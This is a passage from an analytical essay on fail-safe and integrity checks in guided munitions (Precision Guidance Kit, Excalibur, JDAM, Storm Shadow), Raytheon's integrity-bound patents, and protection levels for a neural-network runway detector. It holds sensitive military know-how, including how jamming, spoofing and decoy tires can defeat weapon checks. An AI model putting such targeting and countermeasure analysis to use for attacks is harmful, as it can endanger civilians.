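The Army's published rule has no equivalent of a protection level. The fuze compares the predicted miss with the limit, with no stated allowance for error in the prediction. The prediction relies on the receiver's own position, so the trigger can reliably stop a stray shell only if that position is correct. If counterfeit signals, like those that now affect airliners, shifted the calculated position by 500 m, the fins would steer the shell to a point 500 m from the target. The predicted miss would be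 near zero, and the fuze would arm.

A designer could close part of this gap by adding the two distances:

arm only if predicted miss + protection level ≤ 150 m

If the protection level were 40 m, as in the five-instrument example, the fuze would arm only when the predicted miss was 110 m or less. The protection level would cover satellite faults but not a competent spoofer.

### How many shells land outside the circle

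If shells scatter equally in all directions and their errors follow a bell curve, the CEP alone determines how many land beyond a distance r:

P(miss > r) = 0.5^((r ÷ CEP)²)

For r equal to the CEP, this gives one half, as the definition requires. The kit's required CEP is 50 m, so 150 m is three times the CEP and the probability is 0.5⁹, or 1 in 512. *XM1156 Precision Guidance Kit (PGK) Overview* (Burke and Pergolizzi, 2010) gives CEPs from 94 m to 267 m for the same type of shell without guidance, depending on range.

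| Shell | CEP | Share landing beyond 150 m, if errors follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Guided, as measured in a 2012 test | 32 m | 1 in 4 million |
| Guided, as required | 50 m | 1 in 500 |
| Unguided, smallest CEP given | 94 m | 17% |
| Unguided, at maximum range | 267 m | 80% |

By the same formula, lowering the arming limit to 110 m would stop 1 in 29 shells at a 50 m CEP, instead of 1 in 500. At a 32 m CEP it would stop only about 1 in 3,600, so a margin for navigation error is practical for an accurate weapon but not for a less accurate one.

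The figures for guided shells are too optimistic. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported on 20 kits that soldiers fired in October 2012. The CEP was 32 m, but individual errors ranged from 9 m to 131 m. If the errors followed a bell curve with that CEP, a miss of 131 m or more would occur about once in 110,000 rounds. A sample of 20 is too small to establish the shape of the distribution, but it does not support a figure of 1 in 4 million.

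Other rounds missed by more than a bell curve of this width can explain. In July 2012, three fell far short of the target. DOT&E later listed failures that engineers were correcting, including shells that landed several kilometers short and GPS antennas that broke off in flight. The bell curve describes the combined effect of many small disturbances, such as wind and variations in propellant. A broken antenna is a separate cause with its own probability, so the number of shells that miss by more than 150 m depends mainly on how often something breaks. Aviation risk budgets put faults in separate branches for the same reason.

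### What the tests measured

The Army required 92% of its Precision Guidance Kits to work. Early results suggested that 63% would, and reliability then varied from batch to batch. The 2015 figures come from DOT&E and from Calloway (2015), *Army's precision guidance kit achieves new acquisition milestone, demonstrates high reliability*, an Army article. DOT&E's *Precision Guidance Kit (PGK)* describes the batch the Army rejected.

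| Test | Kits fired | Reliability | Median miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 48 | 84% | – |
| October 2012, first firing by soldiers | 20 | 85% | 32 m |
| 2013, new factory in West Virginia | 28 | 94% | 12 m |
| Batch delivered November 2013, same factory (rejected) | 80 | 83% | – |
| April 2015, back at the original factory | 42 | 98% | – |
| 2015, all evidence for full production | – | 92.1% | 10 m |

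The West Virginia results show why a failure rate measured on one batch may not hold for the next. Investigators traced the 14 failures in the rejected batch to poor quality control at the factory.

Judging the trigger requires knowing how many rounds failed safe and how many strays exploded anyway, but DOT&E's reports give neither number. A fuze that never stopped a stray shell could have the same reliability and median miss distance as one that stopped them all.

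The published figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable the trigger would have to be. About 8% of kits fail in some way. Suppose, pessimistically, that every failure sends the shell outside the circle, and that a commander accepts one explosion there in 10,000 rounds. The fuze could then arm in only one of every 800 failures (0.08 ÷ 0.0001). Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 2,400 stray shells without a single wrong arming, far more than all the failures in the tests above. Engineers could instead feed false trajectories to fuzes in a laboratory, but that would test only the failures they had thought of.

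### The cost of a shell that does not explode

A shell that fails safe still contains its explosive, and somebody may later step on it, plow it up or try to take it apart. Burke and Pergolizzi list warheads of 15 to 24 lb (7 to 11 kg) for the three shells that can be fitted with the kit.

When guidance works, the 150 m rule itself would leave few unexploded shells. The Army planned to buy 102,921 kits. If it fired them all with a 50 m CEP, ordinary scatter would cause about 200 to fail safe. About 8,000 would fail for other reasons, and an unknown share of those would not explode.

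If jamming left 100 shells unguided at maximum range and the fuzes still predicted their misses correctly, about 80 would land unexploded, containing roughly 540 kg of explosive in total. With an ordinary fuze, those 80 would have exploded more than 150 m from the target. Which outcome is worse depends on who is there when the shells land and who returns later, so the same limit may not suit both a battlefield that farmers will return to and a town whose people are still in their homes.

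The trigger also costs money. Stars and Stripes reported in 2015 that the kit cost just under $10,000, compared with about $500 for a common fuze, though most of the difference presumably pays for guidance.

### Excalibur and the safe place to land

Excalibur is a more expensive 155 mm shell that glides to its target using GPS and inertial sensors. Its original halt trigger was a failure to acquire GPS after firing. According to DOT&E's *Excalibur Family of Artillery Projectiles*, a shell that fails to acquire it stays on its unguided path and does not detonate. If a shell acquires GPS but loses it to a jammer near the target, it continues on its inertial sensors and explodes.

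The gunners also choose where an unguided shell will land by aiming the howitzer at a place that the Army considers "safe to discard". The shell leaves that path only after it has a position and begins to steer towards the target. If guidance never starts, the shell is already heading for empty ground and nothing has to divert it. This addresses the hardest condition for a weapon's halt trigger, a safe way to end the flight. The Army seems to have added the feature after DOT&E warned that a jammed shell on an unguided path might endanger friendly forces.

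The feature worked in a test in late 2004, when DOT&E reported that one shell found no GPS signal and fell in the planned area, while two others landed within 7 m of the target. In Alaska in January 2008, according to DOT&E's *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles*, three of six shells hit their targets in extreme cold. Two others failed a check of their inertial sensors and flew to the unguided impact point. The last received wrong GPS data from the device that programs the fuze, an error that a check among satellites might not catch.

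Predicting where the discarded shells would land was harder in practice than in principle. *DOT&E's XM982 Excalibur Precision Engagement Projectile*, a letter to Congress from the testing office, called the Army's handling of that impact point "less than satisfactory" and asked for better software and training.

### The fall in Ukraine

Excalibur performed well where nobody interfered with it. By October 2010, units in Afghanistan had fired 115 shells with 87% reliability, according to DOT&E. In trials of a newer version in early 2014, the median miss was 2 m, and DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* reports that the shell met its accuracy requirement with or without GPS jamming.

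Ukraine's experience was very different. Kyiv Post, summarizing a New York Times article, reports that the hit rate fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August. The underlying Ukrainian report covered nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts from December 2022. The Washington Post describes a similar fall, from over 50% to under 10%, and cites confidential Ukrainian assessments that attribute it to Russian jamming. Ukraine largely stopped using the shells, and the United States stopped supplying them.

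The direction of the change is well supported, but the exact figures are not. Observers counted hits by sight, and in the later months gunners fired far fewer shells, many of which landed unobserved. Kyiv Post points out that nobody has said how close a shell had to land to count as a hit. It also suggests other causes, including wrong target coordinates and gunners skipping steps in a slow programming procedure. Guided shells from other countries, some of which did not use GPS, also became less effective, and the Ukrainian assessments could not explain why.

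The reported costs are also hard to reconcile. A successful strike cost $300,000 at first and $1.9 million later, when one shell in 19 hit. Those figures work out to about $165,000 and $100,000 per shell, so at least some of the numbers must be approximate or refer to different periods.

None of these accounts describes how the misses ended. Three explanations fit the same hit rate:

- Jamming prevented shells from ever finding GPS, so they landed unexploded where the gunners had planned.

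- Shells lost GPS near the target, continued on inertial sensors, and exploded somewhat off the mark.

- Counterfeit signals gave the shells a false position, and they exploded wherever it led them.

The halt trigger worked every time in the first case and never operated in the last, but it is impossible to tell from the hit rate which one occurred. The size of the misses is also uncertain. If misses follow a bell curve and the definition of a hit is unchanged, the CEP has to grow only about 3.6 times, for example from 10 m to 36 m, for the hit rate to fall from 55% to 6%. Most shells could then have landed within sight of their targets and exploded. The hit rate could also have fallen this far if nine in ten shells failed safe and the rest remained as accurate as before.

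To learn whether a weapon that has stopped hitting its targets has also become dangerous, someone would have to record whether each shell exploded and where. A military that buys weapons with halt triggers could make this part of its ordinary battle reporting. Without those records, it will learn only that the weapon is missing.

### Bombs that carry on

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, is designed the opposite way. *Jamming JDAM* (2023), from the British defense research institute RUSI, explains that a jammed JDAM still works but is less accurate. The US Air Force gives a circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the bombs land, of 5 m with GPS and 30 m without it, for flights of up to 100 seconds after release from an aircraft that supplies a good starting position.

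In Ukraine, the misses ranged from 20 m to about 1.2 km in the weeks after Russia began jamming the bombs, according to assessments that The Washington Post obtained. A miss of 1.2 km is 40 times the expected CEP without GPS, so loss of the signal alone cannot explain it. Possible causes include counterfeit signals, an inaccurate starting position from Ukraine's Soviet-designed aircraft, and wrong coordinates. An improved guidance system arrived in May 2023, and the hit rate was above 60% for much of that year.

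A rule like the shell's 150 m circle would have kept a JDAM from exploding far from its target only if the bomb's own position estimate was right. Otherwise, the bomb would have needed a second source of position to check that estimate against.

### Storm Shadow and the stored picture

Storm Shadow, a cruise missile made by the European company MBDA, has such sources. MBDA's *Storm Shadow/SCALP* (2019) describes a 1,300 kg missile with a range of more than 250 km, designed for fixed or stationary targets such as bunkers. It navigates with inertial sensors, GPS and the shape of the terrain below. Near the target, an infrared camera photographs the scene, and a computer compares the images with one that planners stored before launch. The War Zone's *Crashed Storm Shadow Missile Falls Into Russian Hands (Updated)* adds that the comparison selects the point on the structure to hit, and that radio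 jamming cannot affect it.

If a Storm Shadow missile cannot locate its target, it diverts to a crash point to prevent collateral damage, according to UK Defence Journal's *The use of Storm Shadow missiles by Ukraine*. MBDA's datasheet describes the target matching but not the crash point. Neither source states how close the match must be, how often false matches occur, or what state the warhead is in when the missile comes down. Since the diversion is meant to prevent collateral damage, planners would probably want it most where a miss could kill civilians.

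Picture matching checks whether the camera's view is consistent with the stored picture, but a mismatch does not reveal its cause. The missile may be in the wrong place, smoke may cover the target, or an earlier attack may have collapsed the building. A wrong position could also spoil the flight to the crash point, although a jammer that corrupts GPS does not affect the terrain measurements.

If planners photographed the wrong building and took its coordinates from the same photograph, the scene will match and the missile will strike that building accurately. Even a good match produces only a similarity score, which does not convert into a probability that the object is the right one.

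The three weapons with halt triggers check these conditions before they explode:

| Weapon | Is its position right? | Are the target coordinates right? | Is the object what it should be? | Is the attack still permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision Guidance Kit | Only whether the predicted miss is within 150 m | No | No | No |
| Excalibur | Only whether it has found GPS | No | No | No |
| Storm Shadow | Yes, against terrain and the stored picture | Partly, because the scene there must match | Only whether it resembles the stored picture | No |

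Wrong coordinates are a practical problem for guided shells. DOT&E calculated that Excalibur needs a target location accurate to about 10 m for a direct hit, and complained in a letter to Congress that troops lacked tools that could locate targets that precisely. The Precision Guidance Kit's 150 m circle is centered on the programmed location, so a shell given the wrong coordinates will arm over the wrong place.

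Storm Shadow's camera needs only to find one known structure at one known place, which is much easier than recognizing a class of objects, such as any tank. A match does not show who is inside the structure. A 250 km flight at 250 m/s takes about 17 minutes, long enough for a crowd to gather. UK Defence Journal reports that nobody can redirect the missile after launch, so a commander who learned of the crowd could do nothing.

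### Halts that an opponent provokes

In August 2023, a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with car tires covering its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed that the tires were meant to confuse image-matching missiles. This does not establish whether the tires work. The War Zone had earlier suggested that the Russian navy's new paint schemes, or paint that hides a ship's heat, might also prevent a match, but noted that Russia has invested in other countermeasures of doubtful value.

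If the tires work, they turn the safety feature into a defense, because a missile that reaches the right aircraft finds no match and flies to its crash point. The attacker loses a cruise missile each time, and the defender can reuse the tires, which cost almost nothing.

Jamming Excalibur early in its flight has the same effect, because a shell that never picks up a GPS signal does not explode. An opponent gains less from the Precision Guidance Kit's trigger. Jamming makes the shells inaccurate, and the fuze then stops those that would have landed far from the target, most of which would have achieved little by exploding. A halt trigger based on how far a shell is predicted to miss is therefore harder to exploit than one based on appearance or on a missing signal.

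Adding independent checks makes a weapon harder to mislead but easier to stop. Suppose a weapon attacks only if its position check and its picture check both pass, and an opponent can defeat each check 30% of the time, independently of the other. The opponent would defeat both checks in 9% of attacks, and could divert at most that share to a false target. It would defeat at least one check in 51% of attacks, and could stop the weapon in any of those.

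An opponent who recovers a halted weapon may also use it to prepare for the next one. In 2023, Russian forces recovered a Storm Shadow that had come down in a field with its rear half nearly intact. Nobody has established whether it malfunctioned or was shot down, and there is no evidence that it had diverted. The War Zone judged that the targeting system would interest Russia most, because studying it could show how to defeat its target matching. Any crash point on enemy territory carries that risk unless the missile destroys its own electronics.

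Designers can respond by making the trigger harder to set off. Northrop Grumman's *Modernizing the Precision Guidance Kit* attributes the new version of the kit to adversaries' use of jammers, though the company is describing its own product. In the Ukrainian assessments, the GBU-39, a small guided bomb, still hit its target nearly 90% of the time.

Planners could also apply a strict trigger only where a mistake would do serious harm, and let the weapon continue on its remaining checks when the target is isolated. But an enemy who understood the rule would have a reason to park its launchers beside houses.

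## A 2003 proposal to give weapons an integrity bound

The Precision Guidance Kit compares a shell's predicted miss with a 150 m circle but makes no stated allowance for error in the prediction. Ten years before that fuze reached troops, three inventors at Raytheon, a US arms manufacturer, proposed a way to calculate such an allowance. *Method for providing integrity bounding of weapons* (McKendree, Britigan and Habereder, 2004) applied aviation's integrity terms to munitions. Raytheon filed the application on 23 May 2003, and the US patent office granted it as patent 6,796,213 in September 2004.

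The inventors objected to choosing weapons by accuracy alone, because rounds that miss may land very far from the target and enemies increasingly place air defenses beside hospitals and schools.

### A bound for the weapon and a limit for the target

The integrity bound is a distance from the aim point. A munition with a bound of 50 m at an integrity level of 99.9% lands more than 50 m from the aim point at most once in 1,000 firings, on average. The same munition has a larger bound at a stricter level, such as 70 m at 99.99%.

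The alert limit is a zone that contains the aim point and excludes the people and sites that the commander wants to protect. Suppose a clinic stands 110 m from a missile launcher and the warhead can hurt people there from up to 50 m away. The alert limit is then 60 m. The rule is to choose only a weapon whose bound fits inside that limit, so the munition above qualifies at 99.9% but not at 99.99%. The limit also depends on what needs protecting, since a bunker can withstand a closer explosion than an open vehicle.

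| Aviation | Raytheon's method |
|---|---|
| The protection level bounds the current navigation error, and the receiver recomputes it in flight | The integrity bound covers navigation, steering, release and target location, and planners compute it before launch |
| The alert limit is fixed for each type of operation | The alert limit is set for each target, from its surroundings |
| Integrity risk is at most 2 in 10 million per approach | The risk is 1 in 1,000 in the main example, and the user can choose another level |
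| Standards limit how often guidance may be lost | There is no limit on false halts |

Because planners compute the bound in advance, it describes a type of weapon in an expected situation. McKendree and colleagues allow the results to be stored for a very long time before use. A bound computed for open terrain and clear satellite signals would not grow if the enemy began jamming.

The example figures appear to be illustrative rather than measured. The munition with the 50 m bound has a CEP of 20 m. If its errors followed a bell curve, 1 round in 76 would land beyond 50 m, and a circle containing 99.9% of rounds would need a radius of 63 m. The 50 m figure could still be right if something stopped 12 of every 13 of the rounds heading beyond 50 m before they exploded.

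Another example gives a bound of 20 m at 99.9% and 33 m at 99.99%. A bell curve fitted to the first figure would give only 23 m for the second. The bell curve describes only ordinary scatter, so rare faults could account for such a difference.

If no available weapon fits, the inventors suggest changing the engagement, changing the weapon while it is still in design, or accepting a looser integrity level. With a 60 m alert limit, loosening the level from 99.99% to 99.9% permits an attack that was forbidden, at ten times the risk. In aviation, a regulator sets the permitted risk and a pilot cannot relax it. Nobody has that role in Raytheon's method, so an armed force that adopted it would have to set a minimum integrity level.

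### Splitting a risk of one in a thousand

The inventors derive the bound from a fault tree, as aviation engineers do when they divide the risk of a landing approach. The top event is an unintended attack on a protected site, with an allowed probability of 1 in 1,000. Any one of three branches can cause it, so each gets a third of that probability.

| Branch | Allowance |
|---|---|
| **The engagement plan fails** | **1 in 3,000** |
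| – the munition is not released properly | 1 in 9,000 |
| – the map is wrong | 1 in 9,000 |
| – the target location is wrong, or the target has moved | 1 in 9,000 |
| **The munition explodes outside the alert limit** | **1 in 3,000** |
| – it is on a wrong flight path | 1 in 55 |
| – and the go/no-go check fails to stop it | 1 in 55 |
| **It explodes inside the limit but still harms a protected site** | **1 in 3,000** |

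The second branch requires two failures to occur together. The inventors split the logarithm of 1 in 3,000 equally between them, which is the same as taking the square root, and get 1 in 55 for each. They then divide the allowance for a wrong flight path among steering errors (1 in 330), guidance errors (1 in 165) and sensor errors (1 in 110).

The inventors divide the allowances inconsistently. They give guidance errors twice the allowance of steering errors because guidance errors are twice as hard to avoid. But in the first branch, they give release failures half the allowance of a wrongly drawn zone, even though they suppose release failures are twice as hard to avoid. Both splits add up correctly, but only the split between guidance and steering makes sense, because a stricter target for the harder problem makes the whole budget harder to meet.

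An allowance is also only a target until someone measures the actual rate. If every one of the roughly 8% of Precision Guidance Kits that fail sent its shell outside the limit, the check could miss at most 1 in 240 of those shells and still keep the branch within its allowance of 1 in 3,000. For target location, showing an error rate of 1 in 9,000 with 95% confidence would take about 27,000 target reports with no relevant errors.

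### Turning probabilities into meters

Each cause at the bottom of the tree needs a distance as well as a probability. The distance is an error that the cause exceeds no more often than its probability allows, for example 10 m for guidance errors. If there are too few trials to show this, engineers use a model of the fault and must demonstrate that it is an overbound. The simplest method then adds the distances. If they total 60 m, the weapon's bound is 60 m, to be exceeded no more than 1 time in 1,000.

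Adding the distances assumes that the worst errors all occur together and in the same direction. The inventors also describe combining the full probability curves, which can give a much smaller bound. For example, two independent errors along a line might each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 m. Splitting a risk of 1 in 1,000 equally between them gives each a distance of 35 m, for a sum of 70 m. Combining the curves gives 47 m. Unlike simple addition, combining the curves this way requires the errors to be independent.

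The second branch does not fit this method well. The allowances for steering, guidance and sensor errors add up to 1 in 55, so one munition in 55 may exceed the distances set for those errors. The bound holds at 1 in 1,000 only because the go/no-go check is supposed to stop nearly all of those munitions. Without the check, a weapon could exceed the same bound about once in 53 firings. The inventors also add a distance for a failure of the check itself, although it is unclear what distance a failed check has.

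### When one fault causes both failures

Multiplying 1 in 55 by 1 in 55 gives about 1 in 3,000 only if the two failures are independent. The general formula is

risk = P(wrong path) × P(check fails, given a wrong path)

If a tenth of wrong flight paths have a cause that also blinds the check, and the check fails at its usual rate on the rest, then

risk = 1/55 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/55) ≈ 1/470

This is more than six times the branch's allowance. The next table gives the result for other shares and adds the two remaining branches.

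| Share of wrong paths that also blind the check | Risk in this branch | Risk for the whole weapon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 850 |
| 10% | 1 in 470 | 1 in 360 |
| Five sixths | 1 in 66 | 1 in 63 |

A better check would hardly help, because at a share of 10%, the common causes contribute 1 in 550 even if the check never fails for any other reason. To get back to 1 in 3,000, the designer would have to reduce wrong flight paths to about 1 in 350 or remove the common causes.

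The 10% figure is an assumption, but the patent gives reasons to expect some overlap. McKendree and colleagues list signals reflected from nearby surfaces, and changes in temperature, pressure and humidity, both as sources of GPS error and as reasons the check may fail. Guidance and sensor errors make up five sixths of the allowance for wrong paths, and a check that used the same receiver and sensors could miss many of them. It would catch a jammed fin more reliably, because a working receiver would show the munition leaving its path.

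Counterfeit satellite signals are the extreme case because they can cause both failures at once. The tree does not include the possibility that an enemy sends them.

### One in a thousand beside two in ten million

The example risk of 1 in 1,000 is 5,000 times aviation's limit for a landing approach, but the two risks cover different events. Raytheon's covers any munition that lands outside the bound, and many of those would hit nothing that anyone wanted to protect. For example, a stray that lands on the side away from the clinic still counts as a failure.

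Tests can support the looser figure with about 3,000 clean firings, as with a rocket's abort system, while aviation's figure would take about 15 million. Aviation's figure would also be unattainable for a weapon that fails 8% of the time, because the check could miss only about one stray in 1.2 million.

Still, if an army fired 100,000 shells that just met the 1-in-1,000 standard, about 100 would land outside the bound. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the shells a commander aims near civilians.

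### What the tree leaves out

The tree includes wrong coordinates and moving targets. Raytheon dealt with the movement of protected people in a companion patent filed the same day, *Integrity bound situational awareness and weapon targeting* (McKendree, Habereder and Ormand, 2005). Its system draws a "Do Not Engage" zone around each protected unit or site. The zone allows for errors in the reported position and the map, how widely the unit is spread out, and how far it may have moved since its last report. If an operator picks an aim point whose bound and blast would overlap a zone, the system warns the operator or refuses.

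Suppose a friendly squad has a zone of 40 m, and the weapon has a bound of 50 m and dangerous effects out to another 50 m. The aim point must then be at least 140 m from the squad. If the enemy is 120 m away, the planner can aim 20 m beyond the enemy and still catch them in the blast. But if the squad's last report is a minute old and its soldiers may have walked 90 m since, the aim point must be 230 m away. The weapon can no longer reach the enemy, so the strike is refused. This refusal is a halt trigger that works before launch. It depends on position reports from the protected people, which civilians usually cannot send, though the inventors allow planners to draw zones around protected sites that they only suspect exist.

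The tree has no branch for mistaken identity. If an analyst takes a bus for a missile launcher and reports its position correctly, then with a correct map the munition can fly as planned, explode within its bound and kill the people on the bus without any event in the tree occurring. The companion patent would not prevent this, since nobody would draw a zone around a bus they believed to be a launcher. It describes sensors that help identify a target, including systems that identify friendly forces, but the inventors include no probability that these are wrong.

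### Checks made in flight

The 2004 patent relies on the go/no-go check without explaining how it works. Two later applications repeat the original description. *Method for providing integrity bounding of weapons* (McKendree, Britigan and Habereder, 2005) has the same title as the patent, and its first claim covers a system that selects weapons using their integrity bounds. *Method of providing integrity bounding of weapons* (McKendree, Britigan and Habereder, 2008) adds that the chosen weapon's bound must lie within the alert limit, but does not claim a check in flight.

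That check belongs to a separate family of patents, which also began with an application on 23 May 2003. Raytheon's *Munition with integrity gated go/no-go decision*, granted in 2008, describes a munition that tests itself repeatedly on the way to the target. It may test whether the guidance system is working, the fins are steering as commanded, and the munition is on its planned path. One test is whether the projected uncertainty of the impact point lies within the required zone. That projected uncertainty is the closest equivalent to a protection level, and the 150 m check on the Army's fuze has nothing like it.

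A munition that fails a test may wait for a later decision point if it can still abort safely then. The cheaper accelerometer from the spoofing example builds up 10 m of error in 45 seconds. A weapon using it would land about 18 m off if it lost GPS 60 seconds before impact, and about 49 m off if it lost GPS 100 seconds before impact. If the alert limit left room for 30 m of inertial error, the weapon could continue its attack in the first case. In the second, it could fly on and wait for the signal to return, but would have to abort at its last decision point if the signal was still missing.

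Raytheon ties these decision points to what the weapon can still do safely:

- release from the aircraft

- the last point from which it can steer to a safe place

- the height below which fragments from self-destruction would still be moving dangerously fast when they reached the ground

- the height at which a warhead designed to explode in the air would go off

These points serve as the weapon's deadlines, but Raytheon does not state how quickly the tests must detect a fault. The weapon does not respond to a fault that begins after the last point.

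The munition can abort by destroying itself, diverting, disarming, or leaving its warhead unarmed. Raytheon prefers a design that can disarm, because such a munition can abort even when its guidance has failed.

Two features weaken the check. If nobody supplies an alert limit, the munition uses its own precomputed bound as the limit. A weapon with a 200 m bound would then have a 200 m limit, even with a school 100 m from the target, unless planners had already ruled out the strike. Aviation avoids this by setting the limit independently of the receiver's performance. Raytheon also suggests that a munition that accepts new targets in flight could accept a new integrity level over the same link, such as 99.9% instead of 99.99%. A commander could therefore relax the standard after the weapon had begun to fail it.

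In another version, the launching aircraft does the check. It withholds the munition if the munition's integrity bound is too large, and usually reports the reason to the operator. The operator may be an automated system, so the design does not guarantee that a person makes the decision.

### No sign of adoption

The patent record contains no sign that any weapon used the method. According to the Google Patents record for McKendree and colleagues, the 2004 patent lapsed in September 2016 because Raytheon had not paid the maintenance fee, and the company abandoned both follow-on applications.

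Later patents that cite it offer little more evidence that anyone used the idea. Google lists 31, including Raytheon's own work on guided weapons fired in a salvo, a Honeywell method for estimating weapon effectiveness and Lockheed Martin's targeting software. Six concern equipment for wells, so a patent can evidently cite the proposal without using it.

The patent's lapse is also weak evidence against adoption, because it means only that Raytheon stopped paying for the right to exclude others. An armed force could use an integrity bound in its planning software or in a secret weapon without this appearing in any patent record.

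## Protection levels for a neural network that finds the runway

A camera can fix an aircraft's position from the runway ahead, without satellite signals that an opponent could counterfeit. The software that finds the runway is usually a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and it can mark the wrong spot with a low uncertainty estimate. Researchers at Stanford University and A³, a unit of Airbus, adapted RAIM to this problem. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a check for misplaced runway corners, and Bruvik and colleagues added a protection level in August 2026.

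Both papers are about the aircraft's own position. But a network that marks a taxiway as the end of the runway has mistaken one object for another, so the work is also relevant to how far a navigation method can address the identity question.

### From a picture to a position

The system starts with a 224 by 224 pixel image that contains the runway. For each of the runway's four corners, the network scores every cell of a coarse grid, turns the scores into probabilities and averages the cell locations, weighted by those probabilities. The resulting location can fall between pixels. The network also outputs a horizontal and a vertical standard deviation for each corner.

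Training has to make those standard deviations realistic. For an error e in one coordinate and a reported standard deviation σ, the usual training penalty is

penalty = e²/(2σ²) + log σ

If σ is too small, the first term becomes very large whenever the network is wrong. If σ is too large, the second term adds to the penalty on every image. The average penalty is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error.

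A solver then searches for the position and orientation from which the surveyed runway corners would appear closest to the marked points, giving uncertain corners less weight. It calculates where each corner should appear from that position and orientation. The residuals are the gaps between these calculated points and the network's marks, and the system tests them as RAIM does.

Four corners give eight measurements, two more than the solver's six unknowns (three for position and three for orientation). If one corner is wrong, the other three give exactly six measurements, enough to calculate a position but not to check it. Every set of three corners therefore fits perfectly, so the system can detect a bad corner but cannot tell which one it is. A receiver with five satellites has the same limitation.

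### The test on runway images

Valentin and colleagues trained three versions of the network on 10,093 images from LARD, a collection of runway approach pictures, and tested them on 1,261 others. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, and the networks processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop.

For the fault test, they simulated what they call a common failure in every test image, with the network placing the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The residuals were clearly larger than those of the unaltered images, because no aircraft position fits both the correct near corners and the misplaced far corners to a runway of the surveyed length.

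This is good evidence that the check can catch one kind of large mistake. It does not show how often the check would catch the mistakes that networks make in flight, because the error was the same size in every image and the test images came from the same collection as the training images. The researchers had also cropped each image around a real runway, so the test did not cover images without a runway.

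Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the errors in the four corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault if the errors are perfectly correlated. For example, a knock to the camera mount shifts all the corners the same way, and the solver fits the shift by changing its estimate of the aircraft's orientation.

### The formula and a simulated runway

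The protection level of Bruvik and colleagues has the same two parts as the five-instrument example, and the system calculates it separately for each direction and each angle of rotation:

protection level = largest slope × λ + k × σ

As before, the first term covers the largest fault likely to go undetected, and the second covers ordinary errors. The largest slope now comes from the worst corner, with its error in the worst direction.

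The paper permits an integrity risk of 1 in 100,000 and the same rate of false alarms, and assumes that the network misplaces each corner once in 10,000 images. Half of the integrity risk covers ordinary errors, which makes k about 4.6. The other half, 5 in a million, covers faults. One of the four corners is faulty in about 4 images in 10,000, so the check may miss one fault in 80. With two spare measurements, the alarm threshold is 4.8 standard deviations and λ is about 7:

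protection level = largest slope × 7.0 + 4.6 × σ

Bruvik and colleagues applied the formula to a simulated runway 50 m wide and 3 km long. They gave every pixel measurement a random error with a standard deviation of one pixel. They did not use a neural network or real images. The table shows the results for an aircraft 2 km from the runway on a normal 3° descent.

| Direction | Camera finds position and orientation | Another instrument supplies the orientation |
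|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | more than 700 m | less than 140 m |
| Across the runway, and in height | 24 to 52 m | about 2.5 m across, 6 m in height |

The bound is widest along the runway because the camera sees the ground at a shallow angle. At 2 km, one pixel of this camera covers about 27 cm sideways but about 5 m along the runway surface. An airliner can tolerate error in this direction better than a weapon. On a 3° path, an error of 140 m along the runway puts the aircraft only about 7 m too high or too low. A weapon descending at the same angle towards a point on the ground could land 140 m long or short.

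When the orientation is supplied, the sideways and height bounds are well inside the LPV-200 limits of 40 m and 35 m. The paper's risk budget is 50 times looser than LPV-200's, but tightening it to match would raise the bounds by only about a fifth. The orientation is a bigger concern, because these figures treat it as exact. A heading error of 0.05° would by itself move the calculated position about 2 m sideways, nearly as much as the sideways bound.

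At 1 km, using more points cut the bound along the runway from over 400 m with four corners to about 32 m with 20 points and less than 26 m with 30. Quadrupling the number of points roughly halves the part of the bound due to ordinary errors and cuts the part due to faults to about a third. The bound is also proportional to the pixel error, so a network twice as precise halves it.

With the same camera, a large mistake on the ground need not trigger the alarm. From 2 km away, placing the far end of the runway 184 m too close shifts its corners by only about six pixels. A slight change in the aircraft's calculated pitch and height accounts for most of that shift, leaving a disagreement of about two pixels, well below the threshold of 4.8. The alarm would probably stay silent, but little harm would follow because the calculated position would be only a few meters wrong. Because the check measures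 disagreement, a missed 184 m mistake does not imply a 184 m position error, and a silent alarm does not prove that the network found the right corners.

### A fault rate nobody has measured

Satellite fault rates come from decades of records. Bruvik and colleagues point out that neural networks have no comparable record, so the fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner is an assumption. They leave measuring it to future work.

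If only one corner fails at a time, a failure rate ten times higher would increase the protection level by at most 15%. Two wrong corners in the same image are much more serious, because the two good corners supply only four numbers for six unknowns. Some pairs of errors therefore fit a false position perfectly, and no finite bound covers them. With four corners, the system can monitor only one fault at a time and has to subtract the probability of double faults from its risk budget.

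If each corner fails independently in 1 of 10,000 images, double faults use less than 1% of the budget. At a failure rate of 1 in 775, they use all of it, and the system cannot provide a protection level.

It is doubtful that corner faults are independent, because the 184 m mistake moves both far corners together. If 1 in 40 corner faults came with a fault in a second corner, double faults would use up the whole budget even at the assumed rate. The residual check may still catch many double faults, as it caught the 184 m mistake in the test images, but the formula cannot guarantee that it will.

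With at least five points, the system can monitor two faults at once. Adding points along the runway edges would not remove the underlying problem, because snow or a shadow that hides an edge could move every point on it. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 image in 100,000 contains a double fault would take about 300,000 independent images with no double faults. That is more than 200 times the number of images in the 2025 test.

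The formula also assumes that errors follow a bell curve when there is no fault. The 2025 results support this for ordinary images, although the reported standard deviations were slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest raising them by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without that correction, ordinary errors would exceed their part of the bound nearly 30 times as often as planned.

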